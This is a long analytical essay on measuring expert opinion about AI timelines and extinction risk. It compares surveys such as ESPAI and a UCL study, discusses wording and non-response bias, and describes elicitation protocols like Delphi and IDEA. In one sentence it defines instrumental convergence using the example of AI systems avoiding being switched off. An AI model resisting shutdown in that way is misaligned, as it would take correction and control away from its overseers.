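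The survey also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that the milestone would arrive within certain numbers of years. For HLMI, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 in the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any curve-fitting:

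| What respondents gave | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

When AI researchers were asked in 2023 how likely it was that machines would match people at everything within 20 years, the typical answer was 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the version of the question. A reporter could quote any of these accurately.

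Martin Ford asked his interviewees for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. This kind of question produces earlier dates than asking for the chance by a given year, so it can't explain why his group gave later dates than most surveys. Their answers might have implied even later dates if he had asked for the chance of human-level AI by 2050.

Wording had a smaller effect on answers about extinction. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 47% of the group said at least 10%. In a second group, which was asked about only the next 100 years, 41% said at least 10%. A third group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and 51% said at least 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could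 cause the outcome, so the third figure should have been lower than the first. The four-point difference could be chance, but naming a mechanism may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

Some changes made no difference. When the team added biased AI systems to a list of examples of safety research, respondents' views on how much society should prioritize that research stayed the same. Non-experts, however, could be very sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for rare events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are used to numbers, so their answers probably wouldn't shift as much, but nobody has tested this in the survey.

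Random assignment can measure how much answers differ between two versions of a question, but it can't show which version is closer to people's real beliefs, or whether they had a settled belief before they saw the question. Many probably didn't, since only 7.6% of respondents in the 2023 survey said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. A researcher who gives an interviewer a confident date may have just come up with it.

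Survey results can also be reported selectively, much as an interview is edited. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the later date, for full automation. Adamczewski suggests pooling the answers to both questions, which produces a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This makes a better headline than the HLMI date of 2047 alone, because it is harder for people to quote only the result they prefer. But pooling treats the two milestones as the same event, and readers who see only the pooled figures won't learn that the wording of the question affected the answers. Even the people who run a survey can misdescribe what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with one question to its panel of AI experts, and corrected its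 report after readers noticed.

### An expert's own view and the adjusted one

A person who gives a probability may be reporting a private impression or a figure already adjusted for what colleagues think. Hinton gave both in one answer in 2024. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him putting the existential risk from AI at "more than 50 percent". He added that he didn't usually say so "because there are other people who think it's less". He said a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was "sort of 10 to 20%".

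The two figures are now quoted separately. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, presents the higher figure as Hinton's personal estimate. The Conversation used the lower one to introduce its five experts. A reader who saw both might conclude that Hinton had changed his mind, or that one of the sites had misquoted him.

Hinton adjusted his estimate a long way toward other people's, despite his Nobel Prize and his reputation for stubbornness about neural networks. His own estimate was above 50%, and the adjusted one was 20% or less. If he took a weighted average of his own estimate and everyone else's, he gave his own less than 40% of the weight, even if everyone else had said zero.

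Which figure is more useful depends on how many people are asked. If Hinton is the only source, his adjusted figure is probably the better forecast, since it draws on more people's knowledge. A surveyor who plans to combine many answers is better off with each person's own impression, because the surveyor will average the answers and can weight them more evenly.

Suppose three researchers privately put a risk at 60%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 25%. The first is famous, and the other two move halfway towards the famous researcher's estimate before they answer. They then say 35% and 32.5%, and the average rises to 42.5%. The famous researcher's opinion now has two thirds of the weight in the average instead of one third, even though all three filled in the questionnaire alone. A large survey can therefore have some of the same bias as a newspaper that quotes only famous researchers.

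Researchers may also adjust their answers towards a mistaken idea of what their colleagues think. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, and only 10% said "a lot". Yet about 15% of the answers on the chance of HLMI within 20 years were 4% or lower, and another 15% were 75% or higher. Quite a few respondents were probably further from the typical view than they realised.

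An interviewer could fix most of this by asking researchers what they think based on the evidence they know themselves, and what they would bet on after hearing everyone else's views. Hinton answered both questions in a few sentences.

### Interviews with some structure

Some interviews fall between a chat and a questionnaire. In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed a standard list of questions to AI researchers and published their replies, with names, on the forum LessWrong. He asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, so each reply gave three years instead of the one Ford asked for. Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, gave 2018, 2028 and 2050.

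Written replies leave room for people to object to a question. Kruel also asked about the probability of human extinction from badly designed AI. Legg replied that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years, and gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" as the probability of extinction within a year. A survey form with one box for a percentage would have recorded neither the objection nor the uncertainty. Kruel's series was much more structured than an unstructured interview, but it had the same selection problem because he chose whom to write to. His respondents also knew that their names would appear.

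Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, did more to limit selection bias. In February and March 2022 Gates interviewed 97 researchers, 92 of them picked at random from people who had submitted work to two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, which made it harder for people to accept or decline based on their views about it. But very few replied, and Gates acknowledged that this had biased the sample, partly towards friendly people.

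In the first 11 interviews, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates also spent 40 to 60 minutes with each person and laid out reasons to be concerned about long-term risks. When Gates followed up on the full set five or six months later, 51% of researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a good result for outreach, but it means an interview can change the opinions it is used to measure. A researcher's answers after hearing the arguments are evidence of how people respond to them, so only the earlier answers show what the researcher already thought. Because 83 of the researchers let Gates publish anonymised transcripts, readers can check which answers came first, something newspaper readers can almost never do.

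For a study published in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer asked 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 what deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would fail to do on the way to human-level intelligence. She gave them all the same definition of that goal and didn't ask for dates or probabilities. To collect as many different arguments as possible, she included philosophers, neuroscientists and psychologists as well as people who build AI. She didn't claim that the sample was representative, so the number of pessimists in it isn't a measure of expert opinion. Her questions were also leading. One of them, "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?", presupposes that deep learning has permanent limits.

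### What interviews do better

Cremer's 25 conversations produced 40 supposed limitations of deep learning and, more usefully, five questions on which the optimists and pessimists split, including whether neural networks form abstract concepts and whether they would become able to plan as they grew. The optimists thought much larger networks might learn to reason and plan without any big new idea, while the pessimists thought the easy successes would soon run out.

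Readers can check the reasons for a forecast long before they can check its date. The pessimists considered language and reasoning among the skills AI lacked, and AI systems have since become very good at both. Someone whose late forecast rested on that argument should now have an earlier one. When a survey records only "2090", readers can't tell which news should change the forecast.

By asking for reasons, interviewers can also learn whether people who agree on a number agree about anything else. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting programmers to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously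 than academics did. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, which ranks the risk but doesn't give its probability.

Surveys rarely turn up a consideration that their designers hadn't thought of. Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 respondents a list of 11 possible AI-related problems and a space to add another, and only 115 people added one. Typing out a new idea for a stranger takes effort, and no one is there to ask the respondent to explain it. In an interview, an expert can say that a question is bad, and the interviewer can find out why. Grace's team used interviews this way, testing their new questions on researchers and students before putting them in the survey.

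Using interviews to find the arguments and a survey to count who believes them seems clearly better than using either alone. Most press interviews draw out the arguments reasonably well, but readers go wrong when they use those interviews to judge how many experts agree.

### Evidence from hiring

Nobody has randomly assigned AI experts to unstructured or structured interviews and then scored their forecasts. The closest large body of evidence comes from employers, who have compared the two kinds of interview for decades. In a structured job interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and rates the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured one, the interviewer has a conversation with the candidate and then forms an overall impression.

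In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that ratings from structured interviews had an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, the highest of any selection method they considered. The correlation for unstructured interviews was 0.19. Squared, these correlations mean the ratings account for about 18% and 4% of the variation in performance. An influential earlier estimate for unstructured interviews was 0.38, but Sackett's team argued that previous researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers see only the performance of the people they hire.

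In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson investigated why people trust conversations. They had students predict the grades of two fellow students from background information that included past grades. The students also interviewed one of the two. Some interviewees secretly followed a rule that made their answers random. The interviewers didn't notice, and they were as confident in their impressions as those who had heard honest answers. The interviewers' predictions were also less accurate for the person they had interviewed than for the other student, probably because a vivid conversation distracted them from the past grades, which were much more informative. In another experiment, people said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

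This second study applies quite well to people who read about AI. Someone who has seen the survey results and then watches Hinton speak for an hour may feel much better informed, and may give what he said more weight than it deserves. An expert's explanation, unlike random noise, can contain real evidence, but the feeling of having understood someone is a poor guide to how much evidence they gave.

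Sackett's correlations apply less well to interviews about AI. A job interviewer predicts how a candidate will perform, and the employer later finds out. In an interview about AI, the expert makes the prediction, it concerns the whole world, and the outcome may be decades away. Asking every expert the same question would make their answers easier to compare, but we can't use the gap between 0.42 and 0.19 to estimate how much more accurate their forecasts would be. The hiring researchers also didn't measure whether interviewers learned things they hadn't thought to ask about, and learning such things is the best reason to interview an AI researcher.

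## How prominent voices compare with surveys of the field

An interview with a famous researcher can't show how many colleagues agree. Grace (2017) described this problem in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, which presented the answers of 355 machine-learning researchers. A good collection of quotations could show that worry about AI was no longer a fringe view, because many big names shared it. But nobody could work out the spread of opinion from quotations without knowing how many names there were in total and which ones the public never heard from.

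That survey was the first edition of ESPAI, and Katja Grace led three more in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other teams have asked researchers different questions. Some of the results seem to support people who warn about extinction, and others seem to support people who dismiss the idea.

### Who counts as the field

For the 2023 edition, Grace's team wrote to everyone who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal and whose address it could find. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, is the largest survey since then and covers a much broader field. The team invited a random selection of the 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted to a preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. This group includes engineers who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study its effects.

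| | ESPAI 2023 | University College London |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| Invitations | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Started, or gave any answer | 15% | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | none |

The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who *started* the survey (7,595 of 99,516). Only 5,318 finished, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 of them, or 4.3% of the people invited. Counting partial answers is a recognised convention among pollsters, but a reader who sees 7.6% next to the findings will think they are based on nearly twice as many people as they are.

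AI Impacts errs in the other direction when it compares its own 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey. The 15% includes everyone who answered even one question, while the 4% includes only people whose answers the London team kept. If we count only people who reached the end of each survey, the rates are 14% for ESPAI and 5.3% for the London survey, so ESPAI's is between two and three times as high.

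Several smaller surveys cover other parts of the field. Luye Bao and colleagues heard from 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those they approached. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, got answers from 475 members. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to find out why experts disagree about existential risk. About one in ten replied.

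All of these surveys depend on people who publish papers, speak at conferences or belong to societies. Many engineers at the leading AI companies do none of that, and O'Donovan and colleagues worry that researchers will become harder to reach as more of the work moves into companies with reasons to keep it secret. More than three quarters of the respondents to their survey worked at universities or research organisations.

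### A rare worry and a common probability

The London team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, about 126 (3.4%) named existential risk. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 10% for a version of the question about losing control of AI.

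The two results can both be true, although people have used the first to argue that researchers don't take extinction seriously and the second to argue that they do. Respondents ranked their worries for the first question and estimated the probability of a single outcome for the second. If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance and were all certain that AI was already spreading false information, they might all name false information as their greatest worry. Nobody would then have ranked extinction first, even though the median probability they gave it was 5%.

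The ESPAI respondents seemed to have similar concerns. When Grace's team showed them 11 possible problems with AI, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. If the London team had asked them its open question, extinction would probably have come well down their list too.

A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so shouldn't anyone who believes in that chance worry about it more than about fake videos? Part of the answer is that the ESPAI question also covers disempowerment, which people could survive. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Two of the three versions of the question also had no deadline, and people tend to worry less about the distant future.

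Probably the biggest reason is that most respondents had never done this multiplication. Only 10.3% said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Someone who has barely considered the subject and is asked for a percentage may honestly write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", without holding a settled belief that worries them.

Grace thinks these people did not mean a far smaller number, such as one in a million, because anyone rounding such a number to a whole percentage would have written 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant a tiny fraction. Grace's argument is much weaker against the possibility that people meant 1% or 2%, since 5% is a popular round number.

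The London figure has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how finely the team sorted the answers. It used 51 categories, and each answer could go into as many as three. One respondent wrote that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", and the team gives this as an example of its category for unspecified fears about safety, which is separate from existential risk. Four of the categories are close neighbours of existential risk:

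- alignment and control, 4.0%
- advanced AI, 2.0%
- safety, 1.6%
- disempowerment, 1.0%

The categories about losing control, including existential risk, add up to 12%. Some answers may fall into more than one category, so the share of people with this kind of worry is somewhere between 4% and 12%. The largest single category was malicious use, at 10.6%. The London team grouped the answers about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) and reported that nearly 25% of responses mentioned at least one. Grouping the answers about losing control in the same way would have made the 3% look less striking, although even 12% is a small minority.

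O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their list of worries supports this conclusion, but it fits badly with another result, that 51% of respondents agreed AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something quite modest in mind. But many respondents seem to worry most about current problems such as fraud and still expect machines to match people eventually.

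### Famous opinions on the same scale

The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high". Between 41% and 51% of ESPAI respondents also gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. Their question covered a slightly broader outcome, but Nanda's estimate would not have been unusual among theirs. He probably differs from most of them in how he feels about the risk.

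A safety researcher leaving Anthropic made a much more unusual claim, putting the chance above 10% within the next *ten years*, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Grace's team never asked about so short a period. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would add up to 65% over a century, while the ESPAI median of 5% over a century would be about 0.5% per decade. On that assumption, the researcher's estimate for a decade is about 20 times the typical respondent's. The true gap may be smaller, because people who expect very powerful AI soon will put most of the danger in the decade when it arrives.

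Geoffrey Hinton's personal estimate of more than 50% is at least ten times the median ESPAI answer. But the 10% to 20% he gave after adjusting for other people's views is close to the *average* answer, which was between 14% and 19% depending on the version. The average is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Hinton's second number was a good report of what his colleagues thought, though the people whose views he heard may simply have happened to be representative.

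Yann LeCun called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", but more than half of the respondents put the probability at 5% or more, and few people would call a 5% risk of human extinction preposterous. Many researchers do share his priorities, though. In the London survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Most respondents to the AAAI's survey of its members also shared his doubts about today's methods, with 76% saying that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

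Field's survey suggests that ordinary researchers who dismiss AI risk often don't know the arguments for it. His least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would use some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. In ESPAI, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities of disaster similar to or slightly higher than those given by people who hadn't.

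This could mean that the arguments persuade people who hear them, or that people who already find the danger plausible read about it. We can't tell which from either survey, and we can't learn anything from them about LeCun, who has heard the arguments many times and rejects them.

The press is worst at showing how many researchers hold both hopes and fears. Bao and colleagues, as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, sorted AI scientists by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were mainly positive and about 10% were sceptical, so a television debate between an enthusiast and a sceptic would represent fewer than a third of these scientists. ESPAI respondents had similarly mixed views. About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance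 to an extremely bad outcome.

Researchers also raise different subjects from the ones that get printed. Of the 42 Swedish op-eds mainly about AI risk described earlier, 11 (26%) were about long-term risk, more than twice the highest possible share among the London answers. The comparison is rough because the London sample is international and its respondents could name only one worry. Another 5.1% of the London respondents were most worried about hype, which newspapers are more likely to spread than to report as a danger.

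### The researchers who didn't answer

About 85% of the people whom Grace's team invited in 2023 didn't respond. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano gave an example of how much this could matter. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, those who gave extinction at least a 10% chance would make up roughly 40% of respondents but only about 18% of the field. Christiano considered this a significant revision, though a view held by 18% of a field is not fringe.

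The 5% median could shift more easily than that. AI Impacts points out that the 45th percentile is also 5%, so at least 55% of respondents said 5% or more. If exactly 55% did, they would only need to be about 1.2 times as likely to respond as the others for the two groups to be the same size in the whole field. Any stronger bias would mean the true median is below 5%. It might be 2% or 3%, so the headline would be wrong, although the typical researcher would still see a real risk.

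Nobody can rule out a bias this small from the response rate alone, and a 15% response rate isn't unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. Most of Grace's defence is about whether people's opinions affected their decision to answer.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but human extinction doesn't come up until the third page, and many of them had probably left before then. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few of them quit when extinction came up. In 2022 Grace also sent the invitation with different logos, including that of MIRI, which is well known for its warnings about AI. The response rates were similar,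 though this wasn't a careful experiment because she changed other things at the same time.

Her best check was to look only at respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5%. People with so little interest can't have answered to sound an alarm, so it is very hard to argue that campaigners produced the headline figure.

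Surveying the field doesn't exclude every kind of bias. Among people who have thought little about the future of AI, those who find it exciting or strange may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it than those who find it silly, who would probably give lower numbers.

Some researchers refuse because of their opinions. In January 2024 Scientific American published Chris Stokel-Walker's article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". It quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people who expect doom. In 2024 Grace's team gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

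A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that about 10% of non-respondents might be refusing because of their views. She doubted that it was so many, and thought the effect would be small even if it was. The arithmetic supports her, but only just. Out of 100 invited researchers, 85 don't answer, and 8.5 of those would be refusing because of their views. If all 8.5 would have said 0%, and the other 91.5 think like the respondents, 55% of whom said at least 5%, then 50.3 of the 100 would say at least 5%, and the median would stay at 5%.

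Differences between demographic groups matter less. Women answered at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Even if women and men differed by 20 percentage points on some question, correcting for women's lower response rate would move the overall result by less than one point. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to answer, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the survey may slightly understate concern.

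The London team reports no comparable checks. It acknowledges that people who like answering such questions probably aren't typical, and 30% of those who started its survey didn't finish. Even so, the 3% result is harder to overturn than the 5% one. For existential risk to be the greatest worry of 10% of the field, people with that worry would have to be about a third as likely to answer as everyone else. There is no obvious reason why they would avoid a survey about AI's effects on society so consistently.

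### Should anyone ask for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues object more to ESPAI's questions than to its sample. They think that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that a probability of extinction reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain opinion is, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the London team valued researchers' answers as a record of how they currently see the risks, rather than as predictions.

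Grace agrees with much of this. She calls the forecasts inconsistent and unreliable, and thinks people should treat them as rough estimates and respond with more careful analysis. But she sees two reasons to collect them. First, people have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, the public could relax, and a survey can show that it is false even if all its forecasts are worthless. Second, governments can't avoid guessing. When they decide to regulate or speed up a technology, they are already assuming something about how dangerous it is, and thousands of fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

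The first of these reasons is very strong, and O'Donovan and colleagues don't really answer it. It is useful to know that half of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or higher, whether or not they can foresee the future. The second is weaker, because averaging doesn't remove the mistakes that researchers share.

The complaint that probabilities hide diversity seems to apply to the headlines, not the data. Grace's team published the full range of answers, from zero to near certainty, but a newspaper that prints only the median leaves that out. Printing only the "3%" figure from an open question omits just as much, since the people who named fraud or job losses might privately put extinction at 0.1% or at 20%. An open question can reveal worries that the survey's designers never thought of, such as the profit motive, which was the top worry for 3.2% of respondents, but it can't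 measure how likely people think those worries are to come true.

Stokel-Walker's article also raised the issue of ESPAI's funding, some of which came from funders concerned about existential risk. Grace replies that such funding was easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents. She also argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce bias on purpose. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely. But people who worry about extinction are more likely to think of asking about it, so the decision to include the question does reflect the interests of those who ran and funded the survey, even if the answers do not.

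Some of Grace's criticisms of the London survey are now out of date. In October 2025 she complained that the team hadn't been transparent about how it chose its survey population, but the March 2026 paper names the subject categories, the dates and the number of authors. It also says that the analysis left out anyone who hadn't ticked the consent box, which may explain why a fifth of the completed surveys are missing.

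### How quickly the answers age

Comparing a famous researcher's warning from this month with a survey from 2023 or 2024 is unfair because researchers can change their minds quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, only 14 months apart, the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the shift to 2047 was a response to progress or an example of the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The date fits the habit, since it is 24 years after the survey. But the habit would keep the waiting time constant, and here it shrank from 45 years in 2016 to about 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. That looks much more like a reaction to ChatGPT, which came out between the last two surveys. The reaction may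 have been too small, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that AI experts' recent forecasts had still been too slow.

Opinions about policy may have moved as well. In mid-2024, four in ten of the London respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). In the AAAI's survey, 70% opposed halting research on AGI until there was a way to control it fully. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems), according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

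The three questions are different, so the answers don't establish that the field changed its mind in two years, though it may have. Someone who wants frontier companies to slow down but opposes a complete halt to research would have given the majority answer in both of the last two surveys. To measure a change properly, researchers would have to repeat the same question to the same kind of people, as Grace's team does.

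### What researchers think their colleagues think

A reporter with no time for surveys might ask a well-connected researcher what the rest of the field believes, but researchers can be badly wrong about what their colleagues think. Still, Ray Kurzweil gave a fairly good answer in 2018, and Hinton's answer of 10% to 20% was also good.

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey among people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The 480 respondents said whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and for some of these they also guessed what share of respondents would agree. On average, they guessed that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field, but only 17% agreed.

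Most of the field apparently believed that nearly half of researchers held a view that only one in six held. Respondents also overestimated how much their colleagues trusted benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, and underestimated how many thought that linguistic structure and ideas from other disciplines mattered.

The survey reached only about 5% of the active researchers it targeted, so its sample may have been unrepresentative and the guesses about the field may have been right. But for 47% of the whole field to have agreed about scaling, people who disagreed would have had to be more than four times as likely to respond as people who agreed. That bias would be much larger than any Grace found in her comparisons of who responds.

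A more likely explanation is that believers in scaling were unusually visible. In 2022 they included people at some of the richest laboratories, whose large models dominated the news and much of the discussion at conferences. Researchers who doubted that bigger models would be enough heard about scaling constantly and may have mistaken the attention for agreement. If so, the bias that affects newspaper readers also affects the experts newspapers quote. A researcher who tried to summarise the field accurately for a reporter in 2022 would have made the scaling camp sound almost three times as large as it was.

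The metasurvey also shows why it is risky to adjust a forecast towards what "everyone" believes. Someone who gave scaling a 20% chance of being enough, and moved halfway towards a field they imagined was evenly split, would have ended up at 35%.

Asking people to guess their colleagues' answers adds only one line to a questionnaire, and it would be especially useful for questions about extinction. In the 2022 metasurvey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A researcher who agrees but thinks hardly anyone else does may keep quiet about it at work. Another who has read many interviews with Hinton may make the opposite mistake and assume the whole field is frightened.

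## How structured elicitation protocols work

A survey reaches far more people than a reporter can, but most respondents answer alone, in a few minutes, and never hear why a colleague would disagree. Nobody checks how accurate their estimates usually are, either. Researchers in other fields have spent decades working on both problems with structured protocols, in which the organisers decide in advance whom to ask, what to ask, and how to record and combine the answers. ESPAI also fits that definition, but four well-known protocols go further by letting experts learn from each other or by testing them.

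### Delphi

Delphi dates from the early Cold War and replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires.

1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. In a meeting, the first number anyone mentions tends to pull later answers towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Private answers avoid this.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names. An argument from a Nobel laureate then looks the same as one from a PhD student, which removes the halo effect.
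3. Everyone answers again, and the organisers may repeat the cycle. Nobody knows who has changed their mind, so people have less reason to defend an old answer just to look consistent.
4. The organisers take the median or mean of the final answers, so nobody can win by outlasting the others in an argument.

Anonymity hides who holds an opinion but not how many people do. An expert who says 60% and then sees that almost everyone else said 10% may give in without having heard a new argument. This makes agreement in the last round easy to overrate. Suppose a panel's answers run from 5% to 65% and average 25%. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the answers will run from 15% to 45%. The panel will look much more certain, but its average forecast will still be 25% and therefore only as accurate as before.

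### IDEA and SHELF

In Delphi, participants can't question each other directly. The IDEA protocol adds a discussion but keeps the estimates private. Its developers include Mark Burgman, the ecologist who tested whether colleagues can spot the best experts. The letters in IDEA stand for the protocol's four steps.

In the **Investigate** step, experts study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and then a best guess. Thinking about both extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence and anchoring. Experts can also object to the question. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts estimated how well African wildlife and plants survive different land uses. They attended a one-hour introduction, and their feedback often led the organisers to regroup the species before anyone gave an estimate.

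**Discuss.** The experts see the anonymous estimates and talk about why they differ. This helps reduce confirmation bias, because people hear evidence they wouldn't have looked for, and it reveals when experts have read the question differently. The experts don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to choose emerging issues in biological engineering, explains that its organisers kept scores anonymous and didn't seek consensus because peer pressure could distort judgements.

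**Estimate.** Everyone privately answers a second time. A junior researcher who nodded along with a professor can still write down a different number.

**Aggregate.** The organisers combine the answers by a fixed rule, which keeps them from favouring the people they admire.

IDEA usually averages everyone's lower, best and upper values. This is simple, but *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* warns that the evidence for it is mixed. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) show how it can fail in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their lower and upper values gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the quantity. Averaging their probability distributions would instead spread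 the probability over both ranges.

Averaging experts' medians can give a very different result from combining their distributions. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200.

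Unlike IDEA, SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework) asks the group to agree on a single distribution. Experts first write down their own judgements to avoid anchoring on a colleague's. A facilitator then shows how the judgements differ, asks for reasons and makes sure that quieter people speak, so that the most forceful person doesn't dominate. Next, the group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, which people can do without giving up their own opinions. Finally, the facilitator fits a curve to the answer and reads back what it implies, such as a one in 20 chance of a value above 80. Experts often notice at this point that they have been more confident than they meant to be.

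A SHELF session with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun might produce a useful statement of what a neutral listener should conclude from their arguments. But the result would depend heavily on the facilitator, and a reader who saw only the agreed probability distribution wouldn't know how much the two had disagreed at the start.

### Cooke's test questions

Delphi and IDEA normally weight everyone's final answer equally, while SHELF lets the group decide whose arguments matter most. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts and weighting them by their results, an approach now called the classical model. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that these shouldn't be almanac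 questions, such as the population of Venice.

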